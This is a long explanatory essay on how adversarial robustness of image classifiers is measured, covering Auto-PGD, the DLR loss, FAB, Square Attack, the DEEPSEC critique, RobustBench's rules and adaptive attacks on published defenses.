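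In the l-infinity ball, each step has two parts:

z(k+1) = Proj( x(k) + η · sign( ∇L(x(k), y) ) )

x(k+1) = Proj( x(k) + 0.75 · (z(k+1) − x(k)) + 0.25 · (x(k) − x(k−1)) )

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The second adds momentum by moving the image three quarters of the way to the point that step gives, plus a quarter of its previous move. Suppose a pixel's red value was 116 one step ago and is now 118. If η is 4 on the 0-to-255 scale and the gradient is positive, plain PGD would take the value to 122. Auto-PGD adds 3 for the new step and 0.5 for the previous move, which gives 121.5.

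The first step size is twice epsilon, the full width of the ball. With 100 steps, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves η if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, 16 successful steps out of 22 lead to a halving and 17 do not.

2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then. This catches a search that is going round in circles, with many small rises and an occasional large drop.

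After halving the step size, the search restarts from the image with the highest loss so far, since shorter steps are only useful near a good candidate. With epsilon at 8, the step size starts at 16 and can reach 1 no earlier than step 70. The long stretch before the first checkpoint leaves time to explore the ball, and later checkpoints come closer together as the search narrows.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With the usual loss function, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy averaging 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best single version of PGD. Auto-PGD's main advantage is that nobody has to find the right step size. On most of the models where it lost, the largest step size worked best, probably because the gradients were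 so uninformative that large, nearly random steps did better.

### A loss function that ignores scale

Changing the loss function made a much larger difference on some models. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, first turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = e^z(i) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(K))

The loss is −log p(y), where y is the correct class, and its gradient with respect to the image is

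(p(y) − 1) · ∇z(y) + sum over i ≠ y of p(i) · ∇z(i)

If the model gives the correct class a probability p(y) close to 1, the other probabilities and the whole gradient are close to 0.

If a model gives three classes logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and PGD has a usable gradient. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 does not change which logit is highest on any image, so the model gives the same labels and has the same adversarial examples. But the probability of the second class is now e^(−200), or about 10^(−87). Computers usually run neural networks in single precision, a 32-bit format that cannot hold positive numbers below about 10^(−45). In that format, the second and third probabilities round to 0 and the first rounds to exactly 1. Every term of the gradient is then zero, so PGD leaves the image where it is.

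Croce and Hein's new loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), avoids this problem:

DLR = − ( z(y) − highest other logit ) / ( highest logit − third-highest logit )

For logits 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, and leaves the gradient unchanged. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the loss either. If an attack turned the logits into 3, 5 and 1, the loss would be +0.5. A positive loss always means that the model has chosen a wrong class.

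An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the difference in the numerator. It also avoids the exponentials, but it would go from −2 to −200 in this example, so an extreme enough scale could still cause problems. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the older loss was up to 21 points worse than the new one on some models and at most 5 points better.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and nine times with a targeted version of the new loss. Each targeted run pushes the image towards a different one of the nine wrong classes that the model scores highest. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so there the nine runs cover every wrong class.

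Real models have the scaling problem too. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) tested a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues at an epsilon of 8/255. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 90.2% accuracy. When they divided the logits by a million, which does not change the predicted labels, the same attack left 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered that to 2.5%.

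Pang and colleagues said that cross-entropy was unsuitable for attacking their model, used their own loss function instead, and reported 31.4%. Their attack was still far too weak, even though they had adapted it to the model. This supports Croce and Hein's point about tuning better than a case of neglect would.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies such attacks to voting, reports the same difficulty on a network where PGD, a variant with momentum and even Auto-PGD all suffered from gradient masking with the cross-entropy loss. With epsilon at 255/255, an attacker may replace the image with any other, so accuracy should fall to 0%, but in one test it was still 16% under the momentum variant. Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, but this helps little if the loss gives no direction. A researcher who runs only the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD has not done what Croce and Hein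 recommend.

### Two attacks that search in other ways

Most papers on defenses relied only on PGD or a weaker version of it. Croce and Hein therefore added two existing attacks that work differently and so tend to fail on different models.

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), from their 2019 paper, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. At the current image, it treats each logit as if it changed at a constant rate in every direction. The boundary between the correct class y and a wrong class t then becomes a flat surface, and its l-infinity distance from the current image is easy to compute:

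| z(t) − z(y) | / ( sum of the absolute entries of ∇z(t) − ∇z(y) )

If the logits differ by 2 and the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 50, the estimated distance is 2/50, or 0.04, just outside a ball of radius 8/255. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes this 200/5,000, which is still 0.04, so FAB does not depend on the scale of the logits.

FAB finds the point on the flat surface nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original. It then moves to a weighted average of the two, with most of the weight on the first, and overshoots slightly because the surface is only an approximation. Whenever the model gets the new image wrong, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so it finds smaller and smaller changes. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within epsilon. On the network by Pang and colleagues,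 FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling or tuning.

The original FAB computes a gradient for every class at each step, which is slow on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that considers one wrong class at a time and repeats this for nine classes.

The fourth attack uses no gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for a black-box attacker who sees the model's score for each class. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each colour value goes up or down by epsilon. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each of the three colours, sets the whole square to either epsilon above or epsilon below the original. It keeps the square only if this narrows the correct class's lead over the runner-up.

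The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, they start at 29 pixels wide and shrink to 4 by the time the attack reaches AutoAttack's limit of 5,000 queries. Almost every pixel value stays at the edge of the l-infinity ball throughout, because successful changes usually lie there.

Gradient masking cannot affect Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. On k-winners-take-all, a defense whose output has sudden jumps, accuracy was 20% under Square Attack and 79% under FAB. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four attacks on nearly all of the MNIST models.

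### One success is enough

AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any of its four attacks fools the model on it, as the definition of robust accuracy requires. The combined score therefore cannot be higher than the lowest of the four separate scores, and it is often lower. The table gives the results for two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the one by Pang and colleagues and one by Wang and Zhang. The last column shows, for each attack alone, how many of 49 models scored below their published robust accuracy.

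| Attack | Pang and colleagues: accuracy left | Wang and Zhang: accuracy left | Models below published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 69.62% | 21 |
| Auto-PGD, new loss | 0.00% | 29.73% | 45 |
| FAB | 0.00% | 29.10% | 39 |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 66.77% | 17 |
| All four together | 0.00% | 26.93% | 48 |
| Published figure | 31.4% | 66.9% | |

The first network shows why one good attack may not be enough. It would have looked like the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the study under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone, but two of the other attacks fooled it on every image.

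On the network by Wang and Zhang, the four attacks combined give a lower score than any one of them alone. FAB, the best single attack, left 2,910 of the 10,000 test images correctly labelled. The other three fooled the network on 217 of those, leaving 2,693. Cross-entropy Auto-PGD alone would have seemed to confirm the published figure of 66.9%.

Auto-PGD with the new loss was the most reliable of the four attacks and came within 12 points of the best attack on every model. Square Attack left an earlier model by Pang and colleagues with 88.55% accuracy, which Auto-PGD with the new loss reduced to 0.01%.

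### The test on 49 models

The 49 models came from recent papers and make no random choices at test time. AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy below the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. For the exception, AutoAttack left 52.84%, against a published 52.81% that the defenders had needed PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each to reach.

About half of the reductions were smaller than 4 points. Some published figures came from only part of the test set, so the smallest differences may mean little. Using part of the test set cannot explain the large reductions.

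The results also changed the order of the defenses, which is the best argument for running the same attacks on all of them. The network by Wang and Zhang had a published robust accuracy of 66.9%, almost 20 points higher than the 47.04% published for the older, adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, the newer network fell to 26.93%, while the older one fell only to 44.04%. Several other defenses presented as the most robust yet also scored well below plain adversarial training. The differences between the published numbers mostly reflected how hard each group had attacked its own model.

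Croce and Hein also tested defenses that make random choices, for which they had to alter the attacks. They usually averaged each gradient over 20 computations, left out FAB because tiny random variations undo its changes, and averaged Square Attack's results over 20 runs of the model. Randomness had little influence in one family of three models, so they ran the unmodified attacks on one of the three and reused the resulting images on the other two. AutoAttack reduced the published figure by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests, but its users still have to recognise that a defense is random, judge how much the randomness matters and choose the attacks to match.

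Some tuning remained. Croce and Hein chose the constants, and they chose the targeted versions of two attacks after comparing them with the untargeted versions on many of the same models in the main results. This cannot have made any of those models look weaker than it is, because a change to an input that fools a model counts however it was found. But it could make AutoAttack look more dependable than it will be on defenses its designers had not seen.

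Even when the attack is fixed, defenders can still object that an outsider tested something other than their defense. Croce and Hein used the original models where they could and otherwise retrained them with the defenders' code. Some defenders did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so the study omits their defenses.

### Closing the gap with a proof

After any attack, a defender's rivals can still suspect that a better attack would lower the score further. But if a proof gives a lower bound on the score that equals the upper bound from an attack, the score is settled within the threat model.

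Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained networks for which such proofs take little computation. The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest values the attacker may give each pixel and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could take. If the correct class's lead over every other class is positive even at its lowest, no change in the ball can alter the label.

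For example, suppose a network has two inputs, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. One unit computes h = 2a − b, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Another computes g = a + b, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9. If the correct class leads by 2h − g, the lead is at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the attacker cannot change the label.

The method can also miss robustness that exists. If the attacker may change each input by up to 0.12, h can be as low as 0.44 and g as high as 0.94, so the method computes a lowest possible lead of 2 × 0.44 − 0.94 = −0.06. Because this is negative, the proof fails. But h and g depend on the same two inputs and cannot reach those extremes together. The lead is really 3a − 3b. Its lowest value is 0.18, when a = 0.38 and b = 0.32, so the label is safe.

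These errors grow from layer to layer, so the method proves very little about most ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues include the bounds in the training loss, so the network learns parameters that make the bounds tight. Early in training, when the intervals are too loose to be useful, they also use CROWN, a slower method that usually gives tighter bounds.

The share of images proved safe depends heavily on whether the proof method matches the training method. On one small MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues trained with interval bounds, interval bounds proved 89.32% of the test images safe at epsilon = 0.3, while CROWN proved only 34.74%. A low share may therefore mean only that the proof method was wrong for that network.

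The repository for Google DeepMind's *Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* includes an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues' method produced. With epsilon at 0.3, its proved robust accuracy is 93.32%. The repository gives 96.38% under PGD with 20 steps, and Croce and Hein measured 93.96% under AutoAttack. The true value therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. In terms of the 10,000 test images:

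| Images | What is known |
|---|---|
| 9,332 | A proof rules out every change in the ball |
| 64 | No proof, and no attack has succeeded |
| 442 | AutoAttack fools the network |
| 162 | The network is wrong without any attack |

Before AutoAttack, 306 images were unsettled. Better attacks succeeded on 242 of them, and Square Attack alone succeeded on nearly all of those. No attack within the ball can succeed on the 9,332 proved images, so it no longer matters who ran which attack or how well they tuned it. The defender can't dispute the 442 either, because the altered images exist and anyone can check them. The remaining 64 images, or 0.64% of the test set, are still open to dispute.

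This is about as close to a final answer as the field has come, but it was possible because MNIST is easy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the corresponding network in the repository has a proved robust accuracy of 33.30% and classifies only 47.14% of unaltered images correctly. The best network that Croce and Hein tested had 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.69% on unaltered images, but it came with no proof. Defenders at the time had to choose between a low robust accuracy that no attack could reduce and a much higher one that a stronger attack might lower.

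Even a valid proof holds only for the attacks and images it specifies. The 93.32% figure applies to changes of at most 0.3 per pixel value to particular test images. It doesn't cover a rotated digit, a change of 0.31 to a single pixel, or an image that the network has never processed. It also doesn't show whether a real attacker would stay within those limits.

A proof may also describe a slightly different network from the one that runs, because computers round the result of nearly every calculation, while many proof methods assume exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this difference. They searched efficiently for inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims about an already trained network, and they built other networks for which a verifier gave wrong results. Their work shows that a proof that ignores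 rounding is not an absolute guarantee for the program a user runs, though it does not show that any of the 9,332 images is unsafe.

### A minimal test

Croce and Hein wrote that AutoAttack should be the minimal test for any new defense, but that they did not regard it as "the ultimate adversarial attack." On this view, a fixed attack is a screening test. If a defense's accuracy under AutoAttack is far below the published figure, the result refutes the published claim. Running the test takes about as much computing as the evaluations that papers already reported. A good score means only that the defense has passed a test that many earlier ones failed.

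AutoAttack has become so common that people can easily mistake a minimal test for a final one. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of the leaderboard RobustBench, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. When most papers report a single number from the same program, readers may take that number for the robust accuracy itself.

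Later work confirms that a defense's accuracy under a fixed set of attacks is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used an algorithm to assemble the set of attacks. At each stage, it added the attack and number of steps that improved the set most for the extra computing time. They then ran the finished sets, without tuning, on 45 of the top defenses on RobustBench. The results were at least as good as those of existing sets of attacks in all but one case, and better than the best known evaluation in 29.

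Those 29 scores were too high, even though the models had already been through a standard test. This counts against treating AutoAttack as final, but not against fixed attacks in general, since Liu and colleagues also used the same attacks on every model. However, scores from a better set of attacks can't be compared with old scores until someone runs the new attacks on the old models too.

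## The view that scores belong on a public leaderboard

Someone has to run the fixed attacks on every model, old and new, and defenders have little reason to do this for their rivals. Supporters of a public leaderboard want one group to collect the trained models, score them all the same way and publish the results where anyone can challenge them. RobustBench, the best-known such leaderboard, came soon after another benchmark had gone badly wrong.

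### DEEPSEC

Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC at IEEE S&P in 2019 as a uniform platform for comparing attacks and defenses. They re-implemented many published methods, tested them in many combinations, and concluded that all the defenses were "more or less" effective. Carlini replied in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (2019) that most of those defenses had 0% robustness against the best attacks then known.

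DEEPSEC's most serious fault was that Ling and colleagues made adversarial examples for an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones. This tests only whether examples transfer from one model to another, and a white-box attacker can do much more. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, a complaint on the project's GitHub page, Carlini (2019) compared this approach to designing a computer that stores the bytes of each number in a strange order. Existing malware would fail on such a machine until someone rewrote it.

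DEEPSEC also ranked defenses by their average result over all attacks. Suppose four attacks leave one defense with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 90% and 0%, and leave another with 60% each time. The first has the higher average, 67.5% against 60%, but an attacker who picks the fourth attack beats it every time. On CIFAR-10, a defense called NAT had DEEPSEC's best average, although earlier attacks had shown it to be weaker than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

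DEEPSEC's averages also mixed threat models. Carlini worked out that a score of 60% would mean an attacker fails 60% of the time when picking a norm at random (l-infinity 50% of the time, l2 45%, and l0, which counts changed pixels, 5%) and then a random attack for that norm, but no real attacker would choose attacks this way.

Several of the attacks did not work properly either. The table gives success rates on undefended models. The comparison figures for the one-step attack and JSMA, which changes only a few pixels, come from Carlini's re-implementation and from the official code. The other two come from earlier published work.

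| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Comparison figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 30.4% | 66% |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% |
| Basic iterative method | 75.6% | 100% |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% |

DEEPSEC gave no error bars. When Carlini ran its one-step attack 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If two attacks both vary that much, their single-run success rates must differ by about 19 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

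DEEPSEC compared some attacks on different sets of images. Against adversarial training, it reported a success rate of 39% for a one-step attack called LLC, but only 16.3% for ILLC, the stronger, iterative version. It replayed only the examples that had fooled the undefended model, 134 for LLC and 1,000 for ILLC, so LLC fooled the defended model about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

The allowed changes were often too large for the results to be meaningful. DEEPSEC used an epsilon of 0.1 or 0.2 on CIFAR-10, three or six times the usual figure, and as high as 0.6 in other tests. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image grey. At 0.6, the attacker can turn it into a faint version of any other picture, because every pixel can reach any value between 0.4 and 0.6. Ling and colleagues should have noticed that something was wrong when an attacker allowed changes of up to 0.6 on MNIST succeeded less often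 than one limited to 0.2, even though every change within 0.2 is also within 0.6.

DEEPSEC also implemented adversarial training incorrectly. It included unaltered images in the training loss, used a small network where the method needs a large one, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. Carlini checked four attacks and this one defense, and found at least one significant flaw in each.

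### The reply from DEEPSEC

The owner of the DEEPSEC repository replied for the authors on GitHub that the paper's second section defined the setting as "non-adaptive and white-box", with an attacker who knows the model but not that it has a defense. Liao and colleagues had used "white-box" in the same way for their denoiser. The owner added that the strength of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best.

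That last point is true, but it doesn't justify replaying old examples, because running the same unmodified attacks directly on each defended model would have required no special skill. Carlini answered that the restriction belonged in the abstract and beside every general conclusion, and suggested new wording for several sentences. Before DEEPSEC's own presentation, a speaker at another security conference had already misread the paper, quoting it to argue that existing defenses work against white-box attacks.

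The argument over averages took place in another thread, which Carlini (2019) opened under the title *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis*. The repository's owner argued that security is often relative. People consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, though neither is perfectly secure, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues is secure only within a strict limit on the size of the change. Carlini agreed that some imperfect defenses are better than others, but wanted to compare them by their worst case. By that measure, adversarial training is far ahead of PixelDefend. Carlini's argument is stronger, since a worst-case score also ranks imperfect defenses and describes an attacker who might exist.

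Neither reply dealt with the faulty attack code. As of August 2024, nobody had changed the *DEEPSEC* code since May 2019, and 15 issues were still open, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks software projects.

Later benchmark designers tried to avoid these mistakes, with mixed results. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) cites Carlini's list of flaws and presents a new platform meant to be free of them. But Croce and colleagues objected that it covered only five defenses on CIFAR-10 and in a few cases reported higher robustness than the original papers did. They made a similar complaint about a leaderboard built on RayS, an attack that sees only the label a model outputs. RayS was among the best attacks of its type, but attacks restricted to labels still overestimate the robustness of many models.

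### How RobustBench scores a model

RobustBench grew out of an earlier list of AutoAttack results. It has a separate board for each combination of data set and threat model, and every model on a board faces the same limit. The limits come from earlier papers, whose authors chose them so that the correct label should stay the same. By 2021 the boards for adversarial attacks looked like this:

| Data set | Norm | Epsilon | Entries |
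|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 0.5 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 14 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity | 4/255 | 6 |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, too many for attacks that need a lot of computation, so the leaderboard's maintainers drew 5,000 at random and use the same ones for every model. Models on the ImageNet leaderboard may shrink or crop the images in different ways, so attacks on them don't search exactly the same space. The maintainers accept this and treat image preparation as part of a model's design.

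RobustBench also has leaderboards for common corruptions such as fog, with 15 types at five levels of severity. Each score is an average, which would be wrong for an attack but is suitable here because no attacker chooses the corruption.

To enter a model, defenders must have a public paper that describes their method. They must also send the maintainers a checkpoint (the file of the model's trained parameters), which they can ask to keep private. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. If defenders supply only their own AutoAttack score, the maintainers may list it temporarily as "unverified" and can remove it if the checkpoint never arrives.

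The data for each entry include the robust accuracy reported in the original paper. A 2020 model by Rice, Wong and Kolter, for example, has a published robust accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack score of 53.42%. Scores hardly change when someone repeats the test. For one CIFAR-10 model, four runs with different random choices averaged 62.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. Each run took almost 12 hours on one graphics processor.

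The site lists the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found next to the AutoAttack score, which makes the leaderboard less dependent on AutoAttack. In 2021 the top CIFAR-10 model scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% when its developers added another attack. Anyone with a stronger attack can submit a result through a GitHub form. The maintainers want outside attacks partly to discourage defenders from designing models that resist only the standard ones. They have promised to replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning does consistently better on many models with similar compute.

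Researchers can download most of the models from a collection called the Model Zoo and load any of them with two lines of code. Before it existed, they usually tried new attacks on two well-known models, one of them by Mądry and colleagues, which had become poor tests. On the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 points, and some attacks may have fitted that model too closely. The collection also makes it practical to rescore old defenses with a new attack, as Liu and colleagues did for 45 of them.

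### The three exclusions

Croce and colleagues exclude three types of defense from RobustBench. These correspond closely to the three causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018.

1. Models whose gradients are generally zero. Thermometer encoding and other methods that round the input belong here. Attacks without gradients still work on them but are usually weaker, and a smooth approximation of the difficult component has to suit the particular defense, so it is hard to standardize. The maintainers also knew of no defense that relied on zero gradients alone and achieved competitive robustness.

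2. Models that make random choices when they classify an image. Averaging the gradient over many runs often defeats them, but not always. Such a model may also label the same image correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so robust accuracy needs a different definition. The maintainers acknowledge that randomness can bring real robustness and can even support proofs.

3. Models that solve an optimization problem for each input, as Defense-GAN does. Computing gradients through this process is very difficult or very expensive, and attackers usually need loss functions written by hand.

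In all three cases, the maintainers' reason is that no standard test works reliably across such defenses. They considered reliable scores more important than a leaderboard open to everyone. RobustBench adds on its site that these defenses often only make gradient-based attacks harder, but it makes an exception for those with provable guarantees.

### A warning when the weaker attacker does better

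Some models satisfy all three rules and still get a misleading score. The maintainers found one such case in k-winners-take-all, the defense whose output has sudden jumps. Its published robust accuracy was 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%, but most of its attacks performed poorly. Square Attack, the only black-box attack of the four, lowered the accuracy by more than 10 points after the white-box attacks had finished. The original results for thermometer encoding showed the same warning sign. The maintainers then ran Square Attack on k-winners-take-all from 30 random starting points instead of one, and the accuracy fell to 7.40%.

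AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the white-box attacks, or more than 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. RobustBench marks any entry that triggers the warning as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers try further attacks and invite others to do the same. In 2021, k-winners-take-all was the only marked entry.

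The warning appears only when a defense resists the white-box attacks better than it resists Square Attack. If all four attacks fail on a weak model, AutoAttack prints no warning and the model gets a high score, so an unmarked entry may still be unreliable. The exclusions reduce this risk by keeping out the designs most likely to defeat all four attacks. AutoAttack also warns users when a model seems to break one of those rules.

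### What a leaderboard adds to a published claim

Suppose the makers of the invented filter had submitted it to the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and scored 4%. They could not reply that they had meant an epsilon of 4/255, that the attacker knew too much or that the attack was of the wrong type, because the leaderboard's terms are public and the same for everyone. A well-written paper would have ruled out those replies too, but a leaderboard also prevents the makers from choosing the norm and epsilon that make their filter look best.

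With the checkpoint available, defenders can't reply that an outsider tested something else, because nobody has to rebuild the filter from its description and the makers can't quietly change it after a break. After Carlini broke an IEEE S&P defense, its defenders added a component. If the defense had been on RobustBench, the improved version would have been a new entry with its own score, and the old score would have stood.

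A shared program also prevents some mistakes by attackers. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that a 2024 attack, which was supposed to stay within 8/255, allowed changes of up to 160/255. The defense kept some of its robustness when the attack stayed within the proper limit. AutoAttack prints the size of the largest change it made, which would have exposed this error. An outsider who brings a separate attack can still get the limit wrong, but anyone with the altered images and the stored model can check the result.

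The fixed attacks mostly answer the complaint about special tuning, but the complaint could still apply to the column for the lowest known accuracy, since a model that attracts more attention from attackers may get a lower figure than an equally weak rival. The model list published with the RobustBench software uses the lowest known figure, so extra attention can affect a model's rank. The gap between accuracy under the fixed attacks and the lowest known accuracy was only 0.02 points for the top model of 2021, but 11.1 points for k-winners-take-all.

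Defenders can still say they were aiming for something else. Ding and colleagues trained a model to have the widest possible safety margin around each image, instead of a fixed margin of 8/255. Its score of 41.44% puts it last among the defended models on the CIFAR-10 list for l-infinity attacks. That score is a fair measure of robustness at 8/255 but a poor measure of what Ding and colleagues set out to do. The maintainers note such differences under the papers' titles.

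Unlike a paper, a leaderboard can also change when its maintainers find a mistake. In May 2022 the maintainers removed an unnecessary resizing step from the ImageNet corruption tests, and the top two models changed places.

NeurIPS hosted contests in 2017 and 2018 that also tested competing defenses under common rules. As Croce and colleagues point out, each had a deadline and could identify only the best defenses at that time. For example, the denoiser by Liao and colleagues won such a contest but failed completely against ordinary PGD the next year. The contest result is still a correct record of who won, but a leaderboard with a column for later attacks would show the failure beside the original score. RobustML could record later attacks too, but RobustBench also gives every entry at least one strong test.

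### Whether the agreement comes from selection

The main objection to RobustBench is that it leaves out the defenses people argue about most. Its rules would exclude at least five of the seven defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. Thermometer encoding and input transformations give the attacker no useful gradients, stochastic activation pruning and random resizing make random choices, and Defense-GAN runs an optimization loop. If a leaderboard mainly admits models that standard attacks can test reliably, standard attacks and specially designed ones should give similar scores on it.

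The remaining models are also very similar. In 2021 the best entries on the boards for l-infinity and l2 attacks were all variants of adversarial training, and every downloadable model belonged to the same family of convolutional networks. Few people disputed adversarial training even before RobustBench, so close agreement about its variants is weak evidence that a leaderboard can settle disputes over new kinds of defense.

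But selection can't explain everything, because Croce and colleagues found highly overestimated scores for several published defenses even among the models they admitted. The k-winners-take-all defense met the rules, yet its published score was about seven times too high. A common test therefore corrected serious errors within the admitted group.

The maintainers concede much of the objection, writing that the rules could bias the leaderboard and discourage some kinds of research, which they do not want. They argue that reliable evaluation is impossible without the rules, so the alternative to a narrower leaderboard is one with wrong scores. They promise to lift the restrictions once reliable standard tests exist for the excluded types of defense, and name defenses that adapt to each input at test time as a possible next step.

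This is a good reason not to print an AutoAttack score for a random or non-differentiable defense, but a weaker reason to leave such defenses off the site. The maintainers could list them separately, without a rank, and give only the lowest accuracy found by attacks designed for them. A reader who wanted to know whether thermometer encoding works would then find the 0% accuracy from 2018. The leaderboard now doesn't distinguish a broken defense of an excluded type from an untested one.

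### Rules and upkeep in 2026

By May 2026, RobustBench had not relaxed its rules as promised. The description of its software still listed the same three exclusions, and AutoAttack was still the standard test. The project continued to invite new models, stronger attacks and further threat models.

Since 2021, the number of downloadable models in the collection has risen from 39 to 76 for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, including one undefended model for comparison, and from 5 to 30 for ImageNet. Some of the newer models are transformers, so the collection no longer contains only one family of networks.

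The software has changed little recently. In May 2026 the current release was still version 1.1.1, from April 2025, and the latest papers on its model lists were from 2024. As of August 2025, the project's repository had six open issues and had last been changed at the end of March that year. The website has a separate repository, so the maintainers may have updated the leaderboard without updating the software.

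Researchers' time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. In 2021 Croce and colleagues paid two dollars a month to store the models, used free hosting for the website and ran the attacks on their universities' own computers. But only a few researchers are available to check submissions and investigate doubtful scores, and a defense outside the standard rules would take far more of their time.

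## The view that only an attack designed for the defense can test it

Each defense that RobustBench excludes needs an attack designed for it. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that this is true of every defense. A claim of robustness covers every perturbation the threat model allows, but a list of known attacks searches for them in only a few ways, and a new defense may happen to stop those attacks and no others.

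The strength of a pass as evidence of robustness depends on how many weak defenses would also pass. Suppose 10 out of 100 new defenses are robust, and a fixed set of attacks exposes 80% of the other 90. Then 28 defenses pass, and 18 of those are weak. The actual share of weak defenses among those that pass could be higher, because defenders know the fixed attacks beforehand and can try several versions of a method before publishing the one that scores best.

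### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests of their own

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned for the particular defense under test. Almost no defenders ran one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and three co-authors, including Carlini and Mądry, wanted to know whether this meant the newer defenses were robust.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" tested thirteen defenses published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate a clear idea, and where two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, only one was included. The paper reports on every defense selected, so the easy cases were not picked afterwards. All thirteen claimed white-box robustness to changes limited by an lp norm, and the attacks kept to each stated threat model.

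Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses and cut their accuracy to well below the published figures. Most added no robustness. The attacks needed no new techniques, and each was simpler than the adaptive attack in the defenders' own paper. Defenders had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without working out how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues thought that attack papers were partly to blame, because these usually describe only the attack that worked and not how the researchers found it. Their own paper therefore includes the hypotheses and failed attempts for each defense.

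Little remained in dispute. Every group of defenders had released its code or supplied it on request, and the attackers offered to share their code and adversarial examples before submitting the paper. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. The attackers concluded only that the original tests had been inadequate, and wrote that some versions of the same ideas might still improve robustness.

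### Building an attack for one defense

The general rule in the 2020 study is to start with an attack close to plain gradient descent and add complexity only when that fails, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack fails. The table lists the study's other lessons and the number of defenses that illustrate each.

| Lesson | Defenses, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defense at once, including any step that prepares the image | 7 |
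| Find the component that matters and aim at that | 6 |
| Change the objective, for example by aiming for a particular wrong label | 6 |
| Use a loss function whose maximum is a real success | 5 |
| Try other search methods, including ones without gradients | 5 |
| Use a strong attack when combining a defense with adversarial training | 3 |

No lesson applies to more than seven defenses, which supports the claim that no single strategy would have worked on all of them.

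Whether to attack the whole defense or one component depends on the defense's design. If an attacker can compute gradients through the whole defense, it is best to treat it as a single function and avoid extra terms in the loss. A complicated defense may instead depend on one or two components, and the rest fails if they do. One of the thirteen used error-correcting codes, but much of its apparent strength came from a step that computed log(exp(y)), which equals y in exact arithmetic but made the gradients unstable on a computer. Removing that step was enough to break the defense.

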